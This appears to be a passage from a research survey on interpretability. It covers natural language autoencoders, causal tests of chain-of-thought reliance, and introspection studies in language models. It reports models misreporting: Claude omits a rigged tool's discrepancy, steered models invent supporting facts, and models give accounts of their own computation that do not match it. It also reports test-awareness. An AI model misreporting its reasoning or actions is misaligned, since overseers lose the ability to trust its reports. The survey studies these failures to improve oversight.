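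The released open-weight NLAs did much worse than this advice might suggest. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that the original text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the NLAs' claims. One source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation gave three other names, including Kristopher Ellis and Tracy Ellzell. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open-weight models, unsupported claims became more common as the reconstructions improved. Their measure may also count some accurate claims about the model's predictions of upcoming text as unsupported, since the original text wouldn't support them.

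The same explanations contained enough information that a judge model, given only an explanation, could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time.

Dingeto's audit of the released Qwen NLA helps explain how both can be true. Dingeto changed one specific claim at a time and found that the reconstruction got worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. This is a lower bound, because a related control detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Masking the content words, however, ruined the reconstruction, so the score evidently depends much more on the gist of an explanation than on its details.

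The details matter most for tracing a displayed step. The general theme of "n is even, so n² is divisible by 4" is even numbers and divisibility, which is obvious from the text and is also the theme of the false version, "n is even, so n² is divisible by 8."

### Identifying a state without describing it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that reconstructing an activation from an explanation is the wrong way to test the explanation. They imagine an explanation that links an activation to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", then adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the list of words is enough to rebuild the activation, removing the claim about softening bad news would not change the reconstruction score. Replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only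 as far as the new words moved the reconstructed vector.

They conclude that a good reconstruction shows that the text identifies an activation, but not that the text correctly describes what the activation does. Similarly, a witness can describe a suspect well enough for police to pick the right person out of a lineup, yet be wrong about what that person did.

Denamganaï proves that NLAs share the weakness of Adams's printer, which swapped "true" and "false" and still passed every round-trip test. If the verbalizer swapped "even" and "odd" everywhere and the reconstructor swapped them back, every reconstruction score would stay the same, but a person reading the explanation would mistake even for odd. Šekrst and Geld's objection applies even without a swap, because a description can use every word in its normal sense and still be false.

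Denamganaï also measured how well explanations can be used to tell true accounts from false ones. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account and several false versions that changed one or two claims. Other systems then tried to pick the true account using the NLA's explanation. Denamganaï scaled the scores so that 0% is the result with a mismatched explanation and 100% is a perfect ranking.

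The systems for Qwen2.5-7B scored 58% to 74% at picking out the right conversation. A judge model reading the explanations scored only 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B at telling the true account from altered versions. The same judge scored 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself. An activation oracle's answers raised the result only to 19%, so this problem is not unique to NLAs.

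### What causal edits and other checks add

The rabbit experiment answers part of the objection. If the NLA had used "mouse" as a private word for rabbits, adding "mouse" to the explanation would have steered the model toward rabbits. The actual result is good evidence that these words had their ordinary meanings. That evidence comes from what Opus 4.6 wrote after the edit, which is not used to compute the reconstruction score.

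Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words refer to states that affect the output, but point out that the experiments don't establish what those states are. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the reward experiment's result as evidence about a belief the model held. The added vector might instead have acted like a new instruction that even numbers are penalized. The original state could have represented the instructions in the prompt, or just a tendency toward a certain kind of answer.

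Other kinds of evidence can help check NLA explanations. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. NLA explanations mentioned Russian long before the reply, even though the prompt contained no obvious reason for it. This led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not. In another case, the model ignored the output of a rigged tool, and an attribution graph supported the NLA's explanation of why.

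Explanations are much harder to check when nobody can observe the state they describe. Anthropic reports that NLA explanations indicated that Claude was aware of being tested for 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and for less than 1% of real conversations on claude.ai. The measure also rose and fell as expected when researchers steered the model toward or away from this awareness, and it tended to fall when they made the test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond in the same way. The experiments are evidence that some state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but they don't establish that this state is a belief about being tested.

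Šekrst and Geld suggest a routine check that uses the NLA's own parts. A researcher would edit the clause about what a state does and run both versions through the reconstructor. If both versions produce the same vector, the reconstruction score is no evidence for that clause. If the vectors differ, the researcher can steer the model with the difference and see whether its behavior changes as the clause implies. For the even-number step, this could mean changing "uses divisibility by 4" to "uses divisibility by 8" and checking whether the model's next calculation changes to match.

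### Rewarding partial information

Lek and colleagues found that the reward can fail to credit correct information. The reconstructor makes a single guess, so an explanation is rewarded only if it improves that guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the explanation correctly rules out the last two. This halves the possibilities but doesn't help the reconstructor. If it guesses (1, 0), its squared errors for the four possibilities are 0, 4, 2 and 2, which average 2. The errors for the remaining two are 0 and 4, which also average 2. Any other guess of length 1 gives the same averages.

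Their alternative, Flow-NLA (September 2026), models the whole range of activations that fit an explanation. Its reconstructor receives the explanation and a noisy copy of the activation, and has to remove the noise. If the noise makes (1, 0) and (0, 1) look equally likely, an explanation that rules out (0, 1) now helps the reconstructor and so earns a higher reward.

The table gives the share of claims that the original text contradicted or didn't support.

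| Model | Released NLA | Standard NLA, retrained | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | not available | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA's explanations were about as useful as the standard ones for classifying the text, with accuracy within one percentage point for each model. They were 2 to 4 points worse for predicting the behavior of Qwen and Apertus, and about 2 points better for Gemma. The explanations were more accurate than the standard ones, but most of their claims were still unsupported. The new reward still measures how well the text helps to recover the activation, so a false claim can raise the reward if it helps with this.

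### Training the target model to be readable

Dingeto's method, RECAP (July 2026), changes the target model instead of the NLA. During training, it attaches simple linear predictors to one of the model's layers. Each predictor has to recover a designated fact, such as whether a certain word appeared recently, and the model trains on a combined loss:

total loss = language-modeling loss + w × prediction loss,

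where w sets the importance of the predictors. The model therefore learns to store those facts in a form that a probe can read. To check this, Dingeto used new probes that had not taken part in the training.

On the very small model Pythia-160M, 44% of the words named in a new NLA's explanations were in the text, compared with 6% for a version of the model without RECAP. A new probe did better than the NLA. Given one true and one false claim from the explanations, it ranked the true one higher 96.5% of the time, compared with 82.3% without RECAP. Dingeto also simulated an adversary who replaced a true word with a false one, choosing the false word that gave the best reconstruction score. The probe still ranked the claims correctly 95% of the time, while the probe for the ordinary model fell to 51%, about chance. With 64 designated words, any loss in the model's language ability was too small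 to distinguish from zero.

RECAP works because researchers decide in advance what the activation should contain and have exact labels for it. Lean could supply such labels for mathematical text. However, RECAP's benefit didn't extend to words outside the designated list, and it faded within a few hundred steps of further training without the predictors. RECAP makes designated facts easier to find, but the model may not use them, since changing the activations at the chosen layer barely affected its behavior.

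### More layers and tests based on audits

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) that reads one layer can miss information stored at other depths. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built a version for Qwen3-8B in November 2026 that reads 28 layers at once, plus a weighted combination of activations from earlier tokens. The last 50 training steps also used Claude Opus 4.8 to reward true claims and penalize false ones.

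This final phase made claims about the text substantially more accurate. When Bazzani and Mossing used the same kind of supervision throughout training, the verbalizer avoided mistakes mostly by becoming vague. For a notice about a Korean Language Program event, for example, it wrote "academic event or presentation announcement". Even the short final phase raised a judge's vagueness score from 3.2 to 3.6.

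They also designed tests that resemble an auditor's work. In one group, the NLA had to reveal information that Qwen doesn't reliably report, such as when someone wrote a book or what an essay writer's native language was. Qwen did better with the standard NLA's explanations than with the original text for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the questions. This is a good sign that the explanations contain information about the model's internal states that is hard to get by asking the model.

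The new version beat the standard one on most tests, but not at identifying whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. Denamganaï's results suggest instead that the information may be present but left out of the NLA explanations. In Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, a linear probe could find this information, but the NLA explanations never mentioned the hint. The studies used different models and tasks, so both hypotheses could be right.

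Longer training isn't a reliable solution either. Every test score improved during the first 100 training steps, but some later declined even as the reconstructions kept improving. One possible reason is that repeating the original text is an easy way to identify an activation. Bazzani and Mossing trained another version that read activations from 12 consecutive tokens. Its explanations copied an average of 11.2 tokens in a row from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard NLA. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no explanation, reached an FVE of 0.64, while the NLA itself reached about 0.8.

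### Unwritten reasoning steps

NLAs would be especially useful if they could recover steps that a model carried out but never wrote down. So far, the open-weight versions do this unreliably.

Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B answer competition problems without writing any steps. They counted a success if at least one of five explanations mentioned a plausible method, such as "using Vieta's formula". Performance on this test improved early in training and then declined. Mentioning a plausible method is also fairly weak evidence, because a verbalizer that recovers only the topic of a problem can often produce one.

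A stricter test on 123 easy competition problems used the released NLAs for Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. Each model answered 45 correctly without writing any steps. Before Gemma's correct answers, 76% of the explanations at least hinted at a calculation that could have led to the answer, but only 16% resembled a chain of thought. Before its wrong answers, the figures were 14% and 1%. Llama's results were similar. In one of the best cases, Gemma had to find the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), and the explanation mentioned the slope formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer 2.

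Even an explanation like this could be inferred from the problem rather than be a record of how Gemma solved it. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented explanations from the problem statements alone, the best of ten produced reconstructions about as accurate as those from the real NLA.

The released NLAs also performed poorly on individual numbers. One problem is to find how many 24-cent cans of soup someone can buy for a dollar. Across versions of this problem with different prices, the NLAs for Qwen, Gemma and Llama all reconstructed the activations less accurately than a constant guess equal to the activations' average direction, so their FVE on this set was in effect below zero. The true and false versions of the even-number step also differ only in a single number, 4 or 8.

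## Testing whether the model used what it displayed

To test whether a model used a displayed step, researchers change the written step or the internal state behind it, then check whether the answer changes.

### Changing the text and changing the state

An experimenter can change the text by stopping the model after a step, rewriting the step and letting the model continue from there. The experimenter can also change the model's internal state without changing the text, by patching in activations from a run in which the step had different content.

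*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) runs both tests on the same problems. Each problem lists facts about made-up names and asks the model to follow a chain of two to six of them. A short problem might state that the mentor of Blick is Torv, the rival of Torv is Sund, and the rival of Pell is Marn, then ask for the rival of Blick's mentor. The model writes "Step 1: Torv" and "Step 2: Sund", and answers "Sund". If it uses step 1, changing "Torv" to "Pell" should change the answer to "Marn". Because the experimenters know which wrong answer to expect, they can tell whether the model used the new content or was merely disrupted by the change.

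For Qwen3-4B, editing the text produced the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases, patching the activations at layer 8 in 76.9%, and patching at random positions in only 11.3%. One can also calculate from the published counts how often each combination of results occurred.

| Text edit gives predicted answer? | Patch gives predicted answer? | What this supports | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | The model used the step, and the patched state carried its content | 75% |
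| yes | no | The model used the written step, but perhaps through a different state | 13% |
| no | yes | The state matters, but the model ignored or corrected the edited text | 2% |
| no | no | The model didn't use the step, or it had another route to the answer | 10% |

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much the model relies on its steps, especially on the easiest problems, where the two rates differed by 20.2 points. But the patches may have missed some use. Even patching the original fact in the prompt produced the predicted answer only 83% of the time. A patch at layer 8 also leaves the original word readable in the layers below. The effect of patching had disappeared by layer 20 of 36, apparently because later tokens had already read the step from earlier layers. A researcher who tried only layer 20 would have wrongly concluded that the model ignored its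 steps.

The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied less on its steps as the chains grew longer. Patching worked in 68.4% of cases with two steps but only 29.7% with six.

Both tests start from a step that the model has already written. They can show that the model reads the step, but not what caused the model to write it.

### Why an unchanged answer is ambiguous

Suppose a model writes "n = 2k, so n² = 4k², so n² is divisible by 4", and an experimenter changes the last 4 to an 8. The model can still recover the right number from 4k², so its answer may stay the same even if it normally uses the last clause. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) describes this problem in experiments that altered one step at a time. A model can often recover the answer after losing an important step because reasoning chains are redundant.

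Changing 4k² to 8k² as well would close that route, but it would also make the text stranger. *Thought Branches* (2025) studied this problem in scenarios where a model might blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other contexts had effects close to zero, and the models often ignored or quickly overrode them. Replacements that the model generated itself at the same point fit the reasoning better and had larger effects. A clumsy edit may therefore have no effect mainly because it is clumsy, even if the model used the original step.

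Measures of reliance also depend on where an edit is made. *CRoS* (2026) inserted a single sentence revealing the answer at different points in the reasoning. Depending on the sentence's position, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 on a common measure that involves cutting the reasoning short and prompting for an answer, and from 0.36 to 0.54 on another that involves inserting mistakes. The original steps were the same each time, so a single overall score is weak evidence about the model's reliance on any one of them.

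Activation edits can create unusual states too, which is another reason to look for a specific predicted answer.

### Written numbers as program variables

In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (May 2025), Zhu, Wang and Sui tested whether a model treats the numbers in its chain of thought like variables in a program. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B to do long multiplication. They then changed one number in the written working, deleted everything after it, and compared the model's final answer with the one a correct calculation from the altered number would give.

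In one example, the model was multiplying 8493 by 7, and the experimenters changed the first carry from 2 to 4.

| Calculation | Original | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 7 | 21: write 1, carry 2 | write 1, carry **4** |
| 9 × 7 + carry | 65: write 5, carry 6 | 67: write 7, carry 6 |
| 4 × 7 + 6 | 34: write 4, carry 3 | 34: write 4, carry 3 |
| 8 × 7 + 3 | 59 | 59 |
| Product | 59451 | 59471 |

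The model wrote 59471, as predicted. Across 9,999 edits to four-digit multiplications, it gave the predicted final answer 7,383 times, or 73.8%.

In almost half of the 2,616 failures (1,291), the model took a shortcut. In one case, the model was multiplying 7967 by 1000, and an edit changed a carry from 0 to 9. The next written digit changed accordingly, but the model still gave the correct product, apparently because it copied 7967 instead of assembling the product from the digits. Another 767 failures were mistakes in adding up the partial products, which reveal little about whether the model used the edited number. The 73.8% therefore probably understates how often the model used these numbers.

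Zhu and colleagues also tested a grid problem, in which the model finds the path with the largest total from the top left to the bottom right, moving only right or down. The method is called dynamic programming because it builds the answer from the best totals for smaller parts of the grid. Here is the corner of one grid, with the best total for each square:

| Numbers in the grid | Best totals |
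|---|---|
| 15, 5 | 15, 20 |
| 41, 61 | 56, 117 |

The 117 comes from adding 61 to the larger of its two neighbors, 20 and 56. The success rate was higher on these problems than on multiplication, but some edits may have been too easy a test. If an edit changes 20 to 25, the total stays 117 because 56 is still larger. The model then gives the same answer whether it uses the altered number or ignores it, and either case counts as a success.

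These experiments are good evidence that a model can compute with the numbers it writes. However, Zhu and colleagues had trained this small model on exactly these procedures, and the problems were too hard for it without written steps. A large model answering an easy question may rely much less on the steps it writes.

### When the text lags behind the answer

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared what DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS had written at each point in their reasoning with the answer they were going to give. They used three methods:

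- A probe predicted the model's final answer from its activations. It had to combine many token positions, because probes that read a single position performed near chance.
- Forced answering cut the reasoning short and made the model choose an option immediately.
- A text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the reasoning so far and judged whether it had settled on an answer.

On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly require recall, the probe and forced answering predicted the final choice well from the start, long before the monitor could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three began near chance and improved more gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose. A value near 0 means they rose at about the same rate.

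| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.435 | 0.227 |

When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. Throughout, the probe predicted the final answer with more than 90% confidence. On a question about Python, by contrast, the model first wrote in favor of the answer for Python 2, then changed course after writing that the question specified Python 3. The probe's prediction changed at about the same point as the text.

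The probe shows only that the answer was available. Forced answering is better evidence, because the model itself produces the answer without the missing text. But a model that can answer early might still use its later reasoning as a check. On the easier questions, DeepSeek-R1 backtracked or made similar changes of direction about half as often per step when the probe was highly confident throughout, so at least some of the displayed doubt seems to reflect real uncertainty.

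In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) studied problems where the reasoning clearly helped. They made the model answer after every sentence of its reasoning and found that its confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. Gemma 4 often reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%.

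Scalena and colleagues then altered numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to competition problems. The model kept its answer 61% of the time when they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and 95% of the time when they altered 20% of those after it. This shows that the later text mattered less, but the later edits left all the earlier reasoning intact, which the model could still use. When they altered half of the later numbers, the answer changed in 28% of runs, so the text after the boundary could still affect the outcome.

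### Steering a decision before the reasoning starts

An early decision could also shape the reasoning that appears to lead to it. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Therefore I am. I Think* with models that had to decide whether to call an external tool. A probe predicted the decision very accurately from activations just before the first word of reasoning.

To test whether this signal affects the decision, they averaged these activations over cases where the model called a tool (μ₊) and cases where it didn't (μ₋). The difference, v = μ₊ − μ₋, is a steering vector. They then changed an activation h to h + αv, where a positive α pushes the model toward a tool call and a negative α away from one.

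At the strongest settings, steering reversed 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction. (The paper's abstract gives the range as 7% to 79%.) Vectors of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no decisions.

In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool controlled the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play the song. With steering, it noted the same mismatch, then reasoned that it should set the volume to 100. This kind of rationalization was common when steering made Qwen call a tool. On one benchmark, two judge models agreed on how to classify 58 such reversals. In 53 of them, the reasoning included made-up supporting facts, and in the other five, Qwen dismissed a constraint it had acknowledged. Steering away from tool calls more often produced long, hesitant reasoning.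 *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) reports related behavior in six reasoning models that wrote a haiku after researchers planted a topic in their activations.

Text that rationalizes a decision can still affect it. On the same benchmark, steering toward a tool call reversed 62% of Qwen's decisions when the model wrote out its reasoning but only 29% when it didn't. If the early state alone had fixed the decision, the written reasoning should have made little difference. The steering may have changed the text, which the model then relied on. Another possible explanation is that steering continued throughout the response, so longer reasoning gave it more chances to affect the decision. Copying the steered reasoning into an unsteered run would help separate these explanations. If the model still called the tool, the text alone would be enough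 to change the decision.

### The rigged calculator

A model can also appear to report a tool's result when its answer came from somewhere else. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a test in which a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy.

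Claude's answer, 491, differed from the tool's output, so Claude did not simply copy it. But Claude could have worked out 491 while reading the question or recalculated it after seeing the surprising result. The NLA explanations indicated that it had computed 491 in advance and later returned to it. They referred to deception only at the token where Claude contradicted the tool, so the researchers interpret these references as Claude registering the discrepancy rather than planning to deceive.

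An attribution graph showed a similar result. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active across the original problem, before the tool call, and a feature for numbers ending in 92 was active at the tool's output. Both contributed to the final answer. The network therefore contained the information that the tool had returned 492, but the earlier value of 491 outweighed it.

The attribution graph is stronger evidence than the NLA's account because it is more specific, estimating how much each value contributed. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) reports that Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behavior alone. The NLA's account may still be right, but a plausible guess could have produced much the same text. A direct test would be to suppress the features for 491 at the original problem and see whether Claude then reports 492.

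### Explanations written after the answer

Lindsey and colleagues' *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* includes a simple case in which a model wrongly described how it had reached its answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, its attribution graph showed two parallel routes. One estimated the sum as about 92, and the other worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95.

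When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the school method: 6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1, and 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. This arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't match the calculation shown in the graph. Claude presumably learned to explain addition from texts in which people describe carrying, and learned to do addition separately.

### Asking models about planted concepts

Researchers test whether models can report their internal states by inducing a known state. They add a vector for a concept such as "bread" to the model's activations, tell the model that this might have happened, and ask whether it detects anything. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time when the vector was added at the best layer and strength.

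A "bread" vector can lead a model to name the planted concept just by making the word "bread" more likely. This doesn't explain as easily how a model detects that something was added. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that the two abilities depend on largely different mechanisms in open-weight models. Before it was trained as an assistant, Gemma 3 27B reported a planted concept about as often when there was none as when there was one. In another model family, reliable detection first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse responses.

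A model's denial can also mislead. Suppressing the direction associated with refusals raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen model that usually denied that anything had been planted, even though the logit lens showed signs of detection in its middle layers. Giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised its sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9% and increased false reports by only 0.6 percentage points.

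In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that the models may be detecting only that something is unusual. They added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, without changing its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported this as a planted thought. When the models were also given the option of answering that the prompt had been manipulated, neither could reliably tell a manipulated prompt from manipulated activations.

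Newer experiments are stricter. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (September 2026) asked three models to pick which of ten tokens had received the planted vector. All three beat the 10% chance rate, and inserting the concept's name at one of the positions without planting a vector did not have the same effect. These results are harder to explain as a vague sense that something is wrong, because the models had to locate the change.

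In November, *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) asked models that also process images to distinguish a planted concept from something they had seen. Gemma 3 27B falsely reported a planted concept in 3 of 972 trials without one. When asked about its thoughts, it also named the right concept more often than the planted vector alone would explain. Qwen3-VL-8B detected 61% of planted concepts but named only 3.3%, fewer than the 8.7% it mentioned when it wasn't asked about its thoughts.

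These results make it more plausible that some models can report something about their activations, but they don't show that a model can report an ordinary calculation. The planted vector is an artificial disturbance, whereas the parallel routes that produced 95 are part of how Claude normally adds.

### Training models to explain themselves

Training might improve models' explanations of themselves. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo et al., 2025) used existing interpretability methods to produce reference answers about what features represent, how activations affect one another and which input tokens influence an output. After training on tens of thousands of examples, models could answer new questions of these kinds. Training a model to explain itself generally worked better than training a different model to explain it, even when the other model was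 more capable. This suggests that a model has some *privileged access*: information about itself that an outside observer lacks. But a model could also learn any errors the interpretability methods introduced into the reference answers.

Karvonen and colleagues avoided this problem by testing explanations against behavior. In one case, Gemma 3 27B read a short program in which `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 11, but gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When an investigating agent renamed the parameters from `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, the model made this error in only 1 of 30 responses. The parameter names in the input had evidently misled the model, but the test didn't show what happened inside the network.

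They collected thousands of such experiments and trained models to predict whether a change to the prompt would alter their own behavior. The models improved on new kinds of prompts, including questions with planted hints. Training them to write open-ended explanations worked less well. It helped a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model recognize when a hint had influenced its answer, but not an 8-billion-parameter one. On other behaviors, the trained explanations helped weak models predict what would happen but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

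Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of privileged access. When they trained Qwen and Llama models on data about each other, each predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own. Li and colleagues' models answered questions about internal features, so the two results may not conflict. A model could be better than other models at describing its own activations without being better at predicting how it will respond to an edited prompt. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) cites another negative result. Song and colleagues found that models were no better at estimating the randomness setting of their own sampling than that of other models.

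Other recent work gives some reason for optimism. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found that a model's explanations can track changes in its behavior during training even though its training examples stay the same. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), models learned to make decisions long before they could accurately report how they made them, and that ability then appeared abruptly. Good performance on a task is therefore weak evidence that a model can explain how it does the task.

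Karvonen and colleagues gave a predicting agent access to tools that read activations (activation oracles, NLAs or sparse autoencoders), but none improved on reading the transcript alone. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but rarely the connection between them. For changes that did alter the behavior, the NLA's output made the causal link explicit in only 0.6% of cases. The experiment excluded interventions such as patching, because these would come close to running the test that the agent was supposed to predict.

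### Proved steps and used steps

Zhu and colleagues' edited multiplications make it possible to compare proof and use directly. The carry from multiplying two digits is their product divided by 10, rounded down. Lean's division of natural numbers also rounds down, so it can prove the correct carries and refute the edited ones:

```lean
example : 3 * 7 / 10 = 2 := by norm_num
example : 3 * 7 / 10 ≠ 4 := by norm_num
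example : 7 * 1 / 10 = 0 := by norm_num
example : 7 * 1 / 10 ≠ 9 := by norm_num
```

The first two lines are about 8493 × 7, where the model used the carry, and the last two are about a digit of 7967 × 1000, where it copied the number instead.

| Written carry | Can Lean prove it? | Did the product depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in 8493 × 7 | yes | yes |
| 4 in 8493 × 7 | no, it is false | yes, the model wrote 59471 |
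| 0 in 7967 × 1000 | yes | no |
| 9 in 7967 × 1000 | no, it is false | no |

The false carry of 4 changed the product, but the provable carry of 0 did not. Lean can prove that the carry is 0 whether the model multiplied digit by digit or copied 7967. Similarly, Lean can prove the steps in Claude's explanation of 36 + 59, 6 + 9 = 15 and 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, even though the attribution graph shows a different calculation.
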